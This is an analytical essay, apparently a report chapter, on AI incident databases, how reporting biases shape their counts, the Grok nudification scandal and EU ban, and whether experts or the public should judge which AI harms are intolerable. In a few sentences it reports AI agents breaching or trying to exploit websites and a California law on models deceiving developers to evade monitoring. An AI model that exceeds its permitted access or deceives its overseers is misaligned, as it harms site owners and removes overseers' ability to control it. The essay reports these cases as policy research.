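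| | AI Incident Database | AIAAIC Repository | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Submitted reports, mostly news articles | Public events, including submitted reports | Automated news feed |
| Includes harm that didn't happen | Near harm | Potential harm | Hazards |
| Latest figure | Entry numbers up to 1828 (November 2026) | 1,009 incidents and 411 issues (September 2024) | About 18,935 incidents and hazards (November 2026) |

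The OECD figure is about ten times the AI Incident Database's, but this ratio is a poor guide to how much harm either has found. In November 2026 the AI Incident Database featured a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people and a Japanese bus that hit a stone wall without injuring anyone. It counts each as one incident. The OECD's system tends to make the opposite error, splitting one event into several entries. It follows an event for four days, and later articles are likely to become a separate entry.

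The OECD's definitions also leave its models a lot of room for interpretation. In the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, the models classified 850 job cuts at the airline Qantas as an incident, on the grounds that AI had contributed to a violation of labour rights. They classified Microsoft's lobbying against a proposed ban on Chinese data-centre components as a hazard. A trade unionist might accept the first label and an economist reject it, so the choice of definition brings back some of the disagreements a panel would have had.

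### Choosing a category

The AI Incident Database gives these counts for the part of its collection that software has sorted by type of risk:

| Risk domain | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Malicious actors and misuse | 283 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 261 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 219 |
| Misinformation | 109 |
| Privacy and security | 76 |

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, combined all three collections to study 1,331 incidents involving children, 86% of them from the OECD monitor. Sexualisation was the most common harm to individual children, with 316 cases, followed by sexual exploitation, with 131. There were 79 cases of addiction or compulsive use and 69 of self-harm.

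Such a ranking depends on how coders, the people who assign categories, interpret each event. In 2023, pupils in the Spanish town of Almendralejo used an app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into nude images. Jiao and colleagues coded this as harm to the girls' dignity, because the harm lay in how the images depicted them. They could have coded it as psychological harm instead. Under their rules, dignity and identity is the largest category of harm to individuals, with 475 incidents against 409 for psychological harm. If they had coded all 316 cases of sexualisation as psychological harm, the totals would have been 159 and 725.

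Coders often disagree even when they follow the same instructions. The usual measure of their agreement is kappa, which equals (*A* − *C*)/(1 − *C*), where *A* is the share of cases on which two coders agree and *C* is the share expected by chance. Two coders who agree on 70% of cases, when chance would give 50%, have a kappa of 0.4.

For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently read reports of ten incidents. Their agreement, measured by a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers, was only 0.31 for the severity of the harm. It was 0.56 for the incident's risk level under the European Union's AI Act, whose highest level consists of the banned practices. The severity figure is based on 100 ratings, ten for each incident, but the risk-level figure is based on only ten, so one different answer could shift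 it considerably. Still, the reviewers often disagreed about severity and legal status, which someone deciding on a ban would want to learn from the record.

Agreement was better in *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), which classified responses to incidents rather than harms. Two coders reached a kappa of 0.76 overall, but only 0.17 in the worst category. Clearer instructions and discussion can narrow such gaps, and MIT's reviewers settled on a joint answer for every incident, but by then they were working much like a very small expert panel.

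### How an event gets into the record

An event has to pass through several hands before a coder sees it. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters:

1. Somebody can detect the harm.
2. Somebody recognises that AI was involved.
3. A record of the harm survives.
4. The record reaches a person who reports it.
5. The database picks up the report.
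6. The event fits the database's definition.

Losses compound at each step. If half of the harmful events that reached each of the six filters passed it, about 1.6% (1/2⁶) would reach the database. The real proportions are unknown and certainly differ between harms. A chatbot's shocking answer to an American user can go viral within hours. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalises residents of certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. No applicant can afford to pursue the matter, no journalist reports it, and nobody has noticed the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model.

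Journalists have much influence over which harms enter the AI Incident Database. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) notes that they favour surprising or controversial events, that contributors submit only a very small fraction of the events reported, and that almost all the submitted articles are in English. By about May 2026, 123 named people had supplied 4,932 of the database's 5,866 submissions, according to Mengesha and colleagues. Nobody chose these contributors for their expertise or to represent the public, and there are fewer than half as many of them as there were participants in the Delphi study of AI risks.

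Incident databases miss harms that never become public. Some victims don't know they were harmed. A rejected job applicant, for example, may never learn that software screened the applications. Other victims know but decide not to speak. A teenager may know who made a fake nude of her and still not want a reporter to call. Companies can also sometimes keep their failures from becoming public.

A company's prominence also matters. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that the databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. It links OpenAI to more incidents than any company registered with the US financial regulator except Alphabet, Google's owner. That may be because OpenAI's products cause more harm, because more people use them, or because stories with ChatGPT in the headline attract more readers.

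### More incidents from safer chatbots

Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate these explanations for one harm: chatbots that encourage, or fail to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. The AI Incident Database had two matching incidents in 2024 and 12 in 2025. The OECD monitor had eight in 2024 and 77 in 2025, but after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories, only one individual case remained from 2024 and three from 2025.

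They then estimated the number of harmful conversations from figures that OpenAI had published about ChatGPT, assuming that users of other chatbots behave similarly:

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% |

These are rough estimates, and a harmful response doesn't mean the user came to harm. But they suggest that the number of harmful responses rose by about two-thirds while the risk in each conversation fell by nearly half. A legislator who saw only the rising number of incidents might conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous to talk to.

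Attention can also change the totals. The AI Incident Database added 108 entries from November 2025 to January 2026, and 148 from May to July. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) argues that public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiar kinds of failure gradually stop making the news. It says the second effect is probably much stronger. If so, the true increase in incidents is larger than the recorded one. The OECD reports that incidents and hazards have fallen as a share of all AI news.

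### What drug safety researchers measured

Medicine has a much older version of this problem. Britain set up a national system for reporting suspected side effects of drugs in 1964, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies around the world. Much as with AI incidents, someone has to notice the reaction, suspect the drug and take the trouble to report it.

For drug reactions, however, researchers can measure how many reports are missing. They monitor a group of patients closely, count the reactions themselves, and check how many reached the official system. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 such studies from 12 countries in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (2006). In the median study, 94% of the reactions went unreported. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

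If 94% of reactions are missing, each report represents about 17 of them (1/0.06). If the rate were the same for every side effect, a regulator could easily correct for it, and even the uncorrected counts would rank the side effects correctly. The range of rates is the bigger problem. At 82%, a report represents about 5.6 reactions, and at 98% it represents 50. If two side effects have 100 reports each, one could have occurred about 560 times and the other 5,000 times.

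AI researchers have no such figure. Mengesha and colleagues say that news-based databases capture only a fraction of AI harms, but they can't say what fraction, because nobody has a complete count. Researchers can't simply apply the rate for drugs to AI, because doctors are trained to look for side effects, whereas a person turned down for a loan by an algorithm may receive only a rejection letter and not realize there is a harm to report.

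Drug regulators cope partly by using reports as signals of which drugs to investigate. When they see a cluster of unusual reactions to a drug, they look for better evidence of how often it harms people. AI incident databases are well suited to the same use. The Almendralejo case alone showed that schoolchildren could make sexual images of their classmates, however many similar cases went unrecorded.

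### Harms that are rare, slow or new

Even perfect reporting would give a poor picture of rare disasters. The Delphi panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. If one of those risks had exactly a 10% chance in each five-year period, a complete ten-year record would have an 81% chance (0.9²) of containing no catastrophe from it. The absence of one would therefore be weak evidence that the experts were too worried.

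Incident databases also miss slow harms, because these don't produce an event. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors file a study that finds a statistical disparity as an "issue" unless it identifies particular cases. An audit showing that software treats thousands of applicants unfairly may therefore not count as an incident, even though a single fake advertisement does. Jiao and colleagues warn that the high count for sexualisation doesn't prove that it harms more children than emotional dependence on chatbots, which develops in private and rarely gives reporters anything to write about.

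Defenders of databases can reply that events can be recorded before a disaster happens. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries collect near misses systematically, and that nothing comparable is in wide use for AI. Smaller events can also give warning of larger ones. In late October 2026, AI agents operated by a safety-testing firm attempted to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI. The AI Incident Database recorded the attempt the next month. According to the OECD monitor, Australia's prime minister announced a new AI regulator after an OpenAI agent breached a health department website. Neither event was a catastrophe, but both are relevant to the danger of losing control of AI, which once had no real cases.

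Some laws now require companies to report certain warning signs. California's law covers cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, if the behaviour materially increases catastrophic risk. The company must report this within 15 days, even if nobody was hurt. The EU's definition of a serious incident, by contrast, rests mainly on harm that has happened. Mengesha and colleagues add that neither law requires the reports to be made public, so outside researchers may learn little from them.

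This reply is persuasive about near misses but less so about tests. The AI Incident Database leaves out errors that stay inside a test. Another collection could include them, but its contents would depend on which tests people chose to run. Testers check whether a model helps with bioweapons because experts were already worried about bioweapons, so a log of test results would reflect the priorities of the panel it was supposed to replace.

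### From Grok to a ban

In late December 2025 and January 2026, users of the social network X had its chatbot, Grok, edit photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to undress or sexualise them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days.

The European Commission's proposal of 19 November came before the scandal and contained no ban on nudifier apps. The Council's position, which added a ban, dates from 13 March 2026 and the Parliament's from 26 March, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. The two agreed on a text on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The ban has applied since 2 December and also covers AI that makes child sexual abuse material. According to Cuatrecasas,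 organisations that use somebody else's system break the ban only if they use it to make the forbidden material.

Judging by the timing, the Grok scandal was the obvious trigger for the ban, though the ban might have passed without it. The European Parliament's press release on the vote doesn't mention Grok. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the bill through, defended the ban by saying that the apps humiliate and objectify real people, "overwhelmingly women".

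The harm was already known. Almendralejo had happened more than two years earlier, and Jiao and colleagues found that malicious use of AI in incidents involving children had risen sharply from the early 2020s. It is harder to tell what the databases contained at the time, because the date of an incident can differ from the date someone entered it. Atherton and McGregor let editors add a note to explain a large gap between the two. Some of the 316 cases of sexualisation may also date from after the Grok scandal. Still, the press had reported such images well before the Commission wrote its proposal, whether or not anyone had counted them.

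The scandal added evidence of scale, which came from sampling Grok's output rather than counting incidents. Under the AI Incident Database's rules, editors should not create an entry for every image in a campaign, so 3 million images could add a single incident to the total. Mengesha and colleagues say sexual deepfakes have become too common for incident reports to measure, and they call for surveys of how widespread the deepfakes are.

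The scandal also changed who seemed responsible. Jiao and colleagues recorded the main failure in Almendralejo as malicious use, which implies that the pupils were mainly responsible, and listed the unrestricted app only as a contributing cause. Grok was a large company's own product, making the images on request and in public, and the company could have stopped it. That made it natural to regulate the provider's safeguards, as the ban does.

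Luck also played a part, because the Council and the Parliament were already working on a bill to amend the AI Act and could add a prohibition without waiting for the Commission to propose one. A similar scandal a year earlier would have added as much to the databases, but legislators would have had no such bill to amend.

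## Can anyone be an expert on what is intolerable?

Nobody needed special training to see that Grok's images of undressed women were degrading. People who want experts to decide which AI harms are intolerable usually have less obvious harms in mind, such as help with bioweapons, and their argument runs as follows:

1. How severe a harm is, counting both its size and its likelihood, is a matter of fact.
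2. Experts know such facts best.
3. Whether a harm is intolerable follows from how severe it is.
4. Experts should therefore decide which harms are intolerable.

Even if the three premises are true, the conclusion requires a fourth, that whoever knows best should decide. The philosopher David Estlund calls this assumption the expert/boss fallacy. A dietitian may know better than a patient what the patient should eat, but that doesn't entitle the dietitian to choose the patient's meals. Defenders of the argument can reply that a poor diet harms only the patient, whereas a mistake about a pathogen can kill other people.

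### Deaths, dollars and false accusations

Parts of a harm's severity are plainly factual, such as how many people died or how much money they lost. The trouble starts when a panel has to combine them. Suppose that in one year an AI system that screens benefit claims falsely accuses 10,000 people of fraud without a hearing, contributes to two deaths and costs $5 million to put right. In the same year, criminals with voice-cloning software steal $100 million and nobody dies. To say which harm is more severe, the panel has to put a price on a death and on a false accusation:

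| Price of a death | Price of a false accusation | Benefit screening | Voice-cloning fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1,000 | $15.2 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | $1,000 | $35 million | $100 million |
| $10 million | $10,000 | $125 million | $100 million |

The facts are the same in every row. If a death is valued at $10 million, benefit screening becomes the worse harm once a false accusation is valued at more than $7,500, and no measurement of the system could show whether that is too much. The first row's value of a death is implied by the top level of the severity scale that the 272 Delphi experts used.

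Economists have a partial answer, because people reveal a price for risk when they accept money to do dangerous work. Todd Zubler's 1994 review of *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, a book on risk regulation, explains that the economic approach estimates how much money people would demand to accept a given risk, and that different kinds of risk need different valuations. These estimates are facts about people, but somebody still has to decide to use them. Poor workers often accept less money for the same danger, which doesn't make their deaths less severe. Economists also can't use wages to estimate the value of a right to a hearing, because people don't sell that right in any job market.

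### When the evidence is strong enough

Values also affect the factual parts of an estimate. Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough to accept. As Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, that decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient should demand more certainty than someone checking a batch of belt buckles. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

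Suppose an evaluator has to report whether an AI model gives substantial help with bioweapons. Let *p* be the probability that it does, *M* the harm from clearing a dangerous model and *F* the harm from condemning a safe one. Clearing the model has an expected harm of *pM*, and condemning it has an expected harm of (1 − *p*)*F*. The evaluator should therefore condemn it if *p* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *M*). If clearing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as condemning a safe one, this threshold is 1%. If the two mistakes are equally bad, it is 50%. Two evaluators who agree on the biology and both put *p* at 10% could therefore write opposite reports because they weigh the two mistakes differently.

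An obvious objection is that the evaluators should report the 10% and let officials decide. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability of 10% has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 10%. This reply is rather weak, since the scientist could report a range and leave the stakes to others. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument, but thinks science advisers still have to make value judgements for practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they must communicate their results. If a company's rules require evaluators to say whether a model has crossed a threshold, for example, they can't just report 10%.

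A better reply is that scientists make many choices before they have a probability to report. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) discusses a set of rat liver slides from a 1978 study, in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave female rats dioxin, an industrial pollutant, for two years. Pathologists have evaluated the slides three times and counted different numbers of tumours. The paper industry requested the 1990 count, in which seven pathologists used a new classification system and still disagreed. They voted, and an article about the count described four votes out of seven as a consensus. The new count led Maine to relax its regulation of dioxin.

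A pathologist who treats every borderline growth as harmless risks exposing the public to more dioxin, while one who treats them all as cancer risks imposing needless costs on industry. Officials who receive only the totals can't correct for either tendency. Hiding the doses from the pathologists wouldn't have solved the problem, because the two higher doses visibly damaged the liver, and most of the borderline growths were in those groups.

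The size of a study involves a similar choice. Each dose group had 50 rats. If a low dose gave cancer to an extra 1% of rats, there would be about a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) that none of the 50 had an extra tumour, so a dose could look safe merely because the study was small. Someone who tests an AI system 50 times for a failure that happens once in 100 runs has the same chance of missing it. More tests would help, but they cost money, and how much to spend depends on how bad it would be to miss the failure.

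Brian MacGillivray rejects the argument as applied to risk assessment and defends the ideal of science free of such values. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, concede that the criticisms work against some versions of the argument, but reply that no formal method can resolve the trade-offs between errors.

Douglas doesn't allow a pathologist to diagnose tumours because they dislike the chemical industry, since values can't serve as evidence. The argument also doesn't imply that members of the public should classify the slides. But somebody has to judge how bad each kind of error would be, and training in pathology doesn't supply the answer.

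### Frightened people and badly ordered priorities

One reason to rely on experts anyway is that the public may be worse at judging risks. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) argues that people with strong emotions about a harm pay too little attention to how likely it is. In one experiment it describes, people would pay a median of $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid a painful electric shock, they would pay $7 when the chance was 1% and only $10 when it was 99%.

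Sunstein's own experiment gave weaker results. He asked 83 law students how much they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Some considered a risk of one in a million and others a risk of one in 100,000. With a plain description of the cancer, the tenfold increase in risk raised the average payment by 173%, from $71 to $194. With a gruesome description, it raised the payment by 81%, from $133 to $241. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant. Overall, the average payment only about doubled when the risk was ten times higher.

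Sunstein concludes that ordinary people often disagree with experts because they neglect probability, rather than because they have different values. He accepts that experts have biases too, and that people reasonably care about things such as whether a risk falls on the poor. Neither experiment compared experts with lay people, so the results show a weakness in human judgement but not that experts are free of it. Sunstein also accepts that people may do well to focus on the worst case when they can't assign a probability. This may apply to losing control of AI, where estimates of the risk differ enormously.

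Stephen Breyer's *Breaking the Vicious Circle*, published shortly before he joined the US Supreme Court in 1994, made a related case about government. According to Zubler, Breyer blamed public misperceptions, Congress's reactions and scientific uncertainty for three failings: regulators pursued one danger regardless of cost, they chose dangers almost at random, and agencies followed inconsistent standards. A rule on fires in aircraft cabins cost about $100,000 for each life saved, while a rule on hazardous waste cost $4.2 billion. A rule on sewage would have saved one life every five years but caused two extra cancer deaths a year, because it encouraged people to burn the waste.

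Breyer proposed a small, prestigious group of civil servants, insulated from politics, to set priorities across agencies. Joseph Biden, who chaired the Senate hearing on his nomination, called him "presumptuous and elitist". Breyer argued that a few published criteria are easier for Congress and the public to control than thousands of scattered decisions. Zubler liked the economics but objected that people who take medicine have different goals and attitudes to risk, so officials can't find one right answer for all of them.

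Breyer's examples also count against leaving decisions about AI harms to specialists, because the regulators who overspent on a single danger were specialists. His remedy was to employ people who could compare dangers, but an expert on bioweapons has no particular training in comparing bioweapons with job losses.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) argue against Sunstein that people form beliefs about risk that fit their view of how society should be organised, so a fear he calls irrational may express a value. They find the same tendency behind disagreements among experts. Kahan and colleagues also argue that if experts decide by weighing costs and benefits, the law loses touch with people's views of a good society. In *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, a reply to Sunstein, Kahan and Slovic (2006) add that anyone with a real commitment to democracy cannot simply dismiss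 such perceptions of risk as faulty reasoning.

But people can hold a value and still be wrong about a fact. Someone who distrusts large companies may oppose emotion recognition at work partly because they mistakenly believe the software can read thoughts. A panel could correct the mistake and then ask whether the person still objects. If so, the objection probably rests on a value, and the experts have nothing left to correct. Kahan and colleagues also acknowledge a good argument for Sunstein's approach, which is that leaving risk to experts may avoid a divisive fight over whose culture the law endorses.

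### Knowledge from experience

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans agree that technical questions need experts, but they don't think a degree makes someone an expert. In an influential 2002 article, they distinguished contributory expertise, which lets a person do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, which lets a person discuss the work competently with those who do it. People can acquire either kind through experience.

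The standard example is sheep farming in Cumbria, in northern England, after the Chernobyl accident in 1986. The government restricted sales of contaminated sheep and at first expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but some lasted until 2012. Scientists had assumed that the soil would soon lock up the radioactive caesium, as clay soils do, but it stayed available to plants in the peaty soil of the hills. The farmers knew things about the sheep that the scientists did not. When scientists penned sheep to test a treatment, farmers warned that hill sheep do badly in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment.

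Benefits caseworkers could play the same part on an AI panel, since they may know that many claimants miss appeal deadlines because they don't open official letters. This doesn't make every citizen an expert. Collins and Evans would let specialists, with or without degrees, settle the technical questions and leave the political ones to everyone.

Under standpoint theory, the people who suffer a harm have a stronger claim to expertise on it. Philosophers and sociologists such as Nancy Hartsock, Sandra Harding and Patricia Hill Collins argued that people with little power can see things about a society that the powerful miss, because they have to understand the powerful as well as themselves. Collins's example was Black women who worked as servants in white American households and knew both worlds. Most defenders add that this insight isn't automatic and that people reach it by comparing experiences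 and working out what causes them.

As a graduate student at MIT, Joy Buolamwini, who is Black, found that face-detection software didn't register her face until she put on a white mask. In 2018 she and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The systems were wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Her experience suggested what to test, but measuring the error rates required technical skill.

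Standpoint theory is therefore most persuasive about naming harms and describing what it is like to live with them. It helps less when victims don't know they were harmed, or when a catastrophe hasn't happened yet and there are no victims to ask.

### A theorem about diverse groups

Some defenders of lay panels make the bolder claim that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) presented a mathematical result to this effect in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The political theorist Hélène Landemore uses it to argue that including more people tends to improve a democracy's decisions, because larger groups usually contain more ways of thinking.

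A small example, adapted from Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, shows how it works. Three reviewers try to improve a safety rule that has four possible drafts, worth 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Each reviewer either improves a draft or returns it unchanged:

| Draft received | Ana returns | Ben returns | Chloe returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (0.25) | B | A | B |
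| B (0.5) | B | C | B |
| C (0.75) | D | C | C |
| D (1) | D | D | D |

Ana is the best reviewer, with an average result of 0.75, while each of the others averages 0.69. But if she starts with draft A, she gets stuck at B, and so would any number of exact copies of her. Ben can turn B into C, and Ana can then turn C into D, so the group does better than copies of its best member.

The theorem holds only under strong conditions. All the members must rank the possible answers the same way, one answer must be best, and nobody may make an answer worse. Whenever the group reaches an answer that isn't the best, somebody must be able to improve it. Romaniega points out that under these conditions the random group always reaches the correct answer unanimously, which real committees rarely do.

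The mathematician Abigail Thompson makes the main objection in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014). She found an error in the theorem and argued that the corrected version is trivial. If each face of a die stands for one of six problem solvers, fifty throws will almost certainly pick each of them at least once. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly pick the best one at least 50 times, so the "best 50" are 50 copies of one individual. The theorem then compares the whole pool, including its best member, with copies of that member alone. Real experts aren't copies of one another, so the theorem gives an organiser no reason to prefer citizens to them.

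Hong and Page also ran a simulation in which ten random problem solvers beat the ten best. Thompson reproduced it, but the teams she chose to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure did worse than the typical random team. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which also replicated the models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models can't reliably show whether or when.

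For a panel on AI harms, the requirement that members rank all the answers identically matters even more than the clones. People who disagree about whether face-reading at work is intolerable don't share a ranking, so they can't use the theorem to decide whose ranking is right. Different people still notice different things, and that doesn't depend on the theorem. Developers, researchers and journalists recorded different AI risks, which is a good reason to include all of them when drawing up a list, but not a good reason to let the mixed group decide what to ban.

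### From severe to intolerable

Even if experts agreed on how severe every harm was, they couldn't tell from severity alone which harms were intolerable. Britain's upper limit for the yearly risk of death is ten times as high for workers as for the public, although death is equally severe for both. The limits differ because of factors such as who agreed to the risk and who is paid to take it. Employees might also want to forbid face-reading software that causes no measurable injury.

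The experts' argument works much better for the largest harms. Almost everyone would refuse to accept a million deaths for a more convenient chatbot, so if experts establish that a system will cause that many, there is little left to argue about. But experts deal in probabilities. If a system had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a million deaths and a good chance of curing a common cancer, people who agreed on both probabilities could still disagree about whether to allow it.

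### Three reasons to ask lay people, and three panels

In 1990 the political scientist Daniel Fiorino gave three arguments for involving lay people in decisions about risk. Organisers often cite them together, but they justify different panels, as the benefit-screening system shows.

If the aim is better judgements, the panel needs people who know things that others don't. It might have a dozen members, including caseworkers, fraud investigators and claimants whom the system wrongly accused. They needn't be representative of the population, and organisers can stop recruiting when new members no longer add new knowledge.

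Fiorino's second argument is that participation makes decisions more legitimate, so that people accept them. For this purpose, organisers would want to include groups that could otherwise reject the result, such as claimants' groups, trade unions and taxpayers' associations, or to choose members by a lottery that the public regards as fair. A panel that nobody has heard of would not help, however able its members, and neither would one whose members suspect that ministers have already decided, as some did in the British debate on GM crops.

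His remaining argument is that in a democracy people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not they know anything useful or would cause trouble if ignored. A small panel gives few of them that say. If five million people claim benefits and an assembly has 40 seats, each claimant has a one in 125,000 chance of a place. A vote or an open consultation at least gives everyone an opportunity. Organisers who say only that they "involved the public" haven't said which of these aims they had.

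### Dividing the four steps

If deciding what is intolerable is partly a question of fact and partly one of value, different people should handle the four steps from a list to a ban. Almost anyone should be able to name harms, because missing one can be much worse than listing one too many. Rating the harms should fall mainly to experts, including those whose expertise comes from experience. The public or its representatives should decide where harm becomes intolerable, since they will live with the risk and with the loss of whatever a ban stops. Legislators should write the rule, with technical help so that it forbids what they intend.

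The division is least clear between rating harms and setting the line. Raters need to know how bad each error would be before they can classify a borderline case, and they need to know how much weight to give each harm before they can add deaths to false accusations. Britain tried to separate the two jobs for workplace chemicals, but the committee that assessed the science still had to decide what counted as "minimal" risk. Experts can reduce the problem by publishing their ratings under several sets of values, as in the table above, and letting others choose. That soon becomes unwieldy, because three possible weights for a death and three for a false accusation give nine sets of results.

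Setting the threshold before the ratings arrive stops a panel from choosing one to suit its favourite ban, but people often find out what they can't accept only when they see a particular case. Many of the British jurors who had been uneasy about automated decisions in general, for example, chose the unexplained system for matching kidneys. Forbidding any revision will therefore sometimes leave a panel with a threshold its members no longer believe in, though allowing free revision would let them fit the threshold to the ban they want.

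The people who write the rule can also change what counts as intolerable. The EU's ban on nudifiers exempts some systems with "reasonable" safeguards, so whoever interprets "reasonable" decides how many sexual images of real people the law will tolerate.

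## Do experts and the public rank harms differently?

Consulting experts rather than the public matters only if their answers differ, which can happen in three ways. One group may be more worried than the other about every harm. The groups may rank the harms in a different order. Or they may be equally worried about a harm but disagree about whether to ban its cause. None of these differences implies the others. For example, if the public rated every harm one point higher than experts did, both groups would still rank the harms in the same order.

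### Nuclear power, first or twentieth

From 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and their colleagues published a series of studies in which people gave numerical ratings to the risks of activities and technologies. *Rating the Risks* compares 15 experts in risk assessment with three lay groups: students, members of the League of Women Voters (an American civic organisation) and members of the Active Club, a service club. Each participant ranked 30 items, such as vaccinations and handguns, by risk. They gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the lowest item.

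College students and members of the League of Women Voters ranked nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies. Active Club members ranked it 8th and experts ranked it 20th, a contrast that Slovic made famous in *Perception of risk* (1987). The experts ranked X-rays, surgery and swimming higher than the lay groups did.

The psychologists had estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the items. The experts' ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with these estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match. The correlation was 0.62 for the League, 0.56 for the Active Club and 0.50 for the students. The psychologists concluded that the experts equated risk with yearly deaths, while lay people also considered other things.

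One of those things was the chance of a disaster. Nearly 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people if the next year were disastrous, and over a quarter expected 100,000 deaths. An official study of reactor safety estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, not counting later deaths from cancer.

Risk ratings also tracked dread. Participants rated each item on nine characteristics, including how much people dread it, whether they face it voluntarily and how familiar it is. Nuclear power scored at or near the bad end of every scale. Together, dread, the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal, and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years closely predicted the students' and League members' risk ratings, with a correlation of 0.95. Slovic later grouped such characteristics into two factors, dread and unfamiliarity,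 and found that dread mattered more.

The experts' risk ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics, even though experts and lay people described the technologies in much the same way. The experts agreed that nuclear power was involuntary, unfamiliar and dreadful, but they didn't count any of that as risk. Much of the gap between the public's ranking of nuclear power (1st) and the experts' (20th) therefore comes from what each group meant by "risk", and better information about reactors might not have closed it.

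Later comparisons found similar gaps. *The perception gap* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2012) reports that most radiation experts consider nuclear power and nuclear waste less risky than the public does, but consider X-rays and radon, a natural radioactive gas, riskier. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences over chemicals. Toxicologists saw similar risks in chemicals and prescription drugs, while lay people disliked chemicals and thought well of medicines.

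### A budget closer to the polls

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) found the same kind of gap between its staff's views and public opinion polls. For *Unfinished Business* (1987), about 75 EPA managers and specialists compared 31 environmental problems. They considered indoor air pollution and pesticides greater risks than hazardous waste sites. According to RACHEL's Hazardous Waste News, an environmental newsletter, the agency noted that public concern was high for chemical waste and chemical plant accidents, medium for pesticides and oil spills, and low for indoor air pollution and global warming.

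The EPA's spending followed the public's priorities more closely than its staff's. The agency's Science Advisory Board had 39 scientists and other experts review the ranking. The board found that funding was closer to public opinion than to scientific assessments of risk, according to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

This doesn't prove that public opinion set the budget. Morgenstern (1987), in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems*, also blames detailed instructions in the law, bureaucratic habits and poor data. The staff ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, and *Unfinished Business* acknowledged that some problems ranked low because the agency was already working on them. Cutting the budget for those problems could make them dangerous again.

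Lee Thomas, who ran the agency, gave two explanations for the mismatch in an interview in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987). He thought the agency needed to explain risks better. He also said the public cares whether a risk is voluntary, familiar and fairly shared, and that the staff's assessment had left out those qualities. If the second explanation is right, a better-informed public might still have put waste sites first.

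### Nine studies with poor controls

*Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (Rowe and Wright, 2001) reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people and found little evidence that experts judge risk differently or more accurately. The early studies included few experts, and the later ones compared groups that differed in many ways besides expertise.

*Aviation Risk Perception* (Thomson, Önkal and colleagues, 2004) cites a study that compared experts and lay people on the millennium bug, the fear that computers would fail in the year 2000. Among the experts, 93% were men, compared with 63% of the lay people, and 88% were highly educated, compared with 41%. The experts were also ten years younger on average. Age, sex and education all correlate with how people judge risk, so the comparison can't show how much knowing about computers affected the experts' judgments.

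Two later studies tested whether experts were more accurate. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2002), in *An Empirical Test of the Relative Validity of Expert and Lay Judgments*, asked insurance underwriters and university students about life-threatening events. The underwriters did modestly better, but both groups ranked the events quite well.

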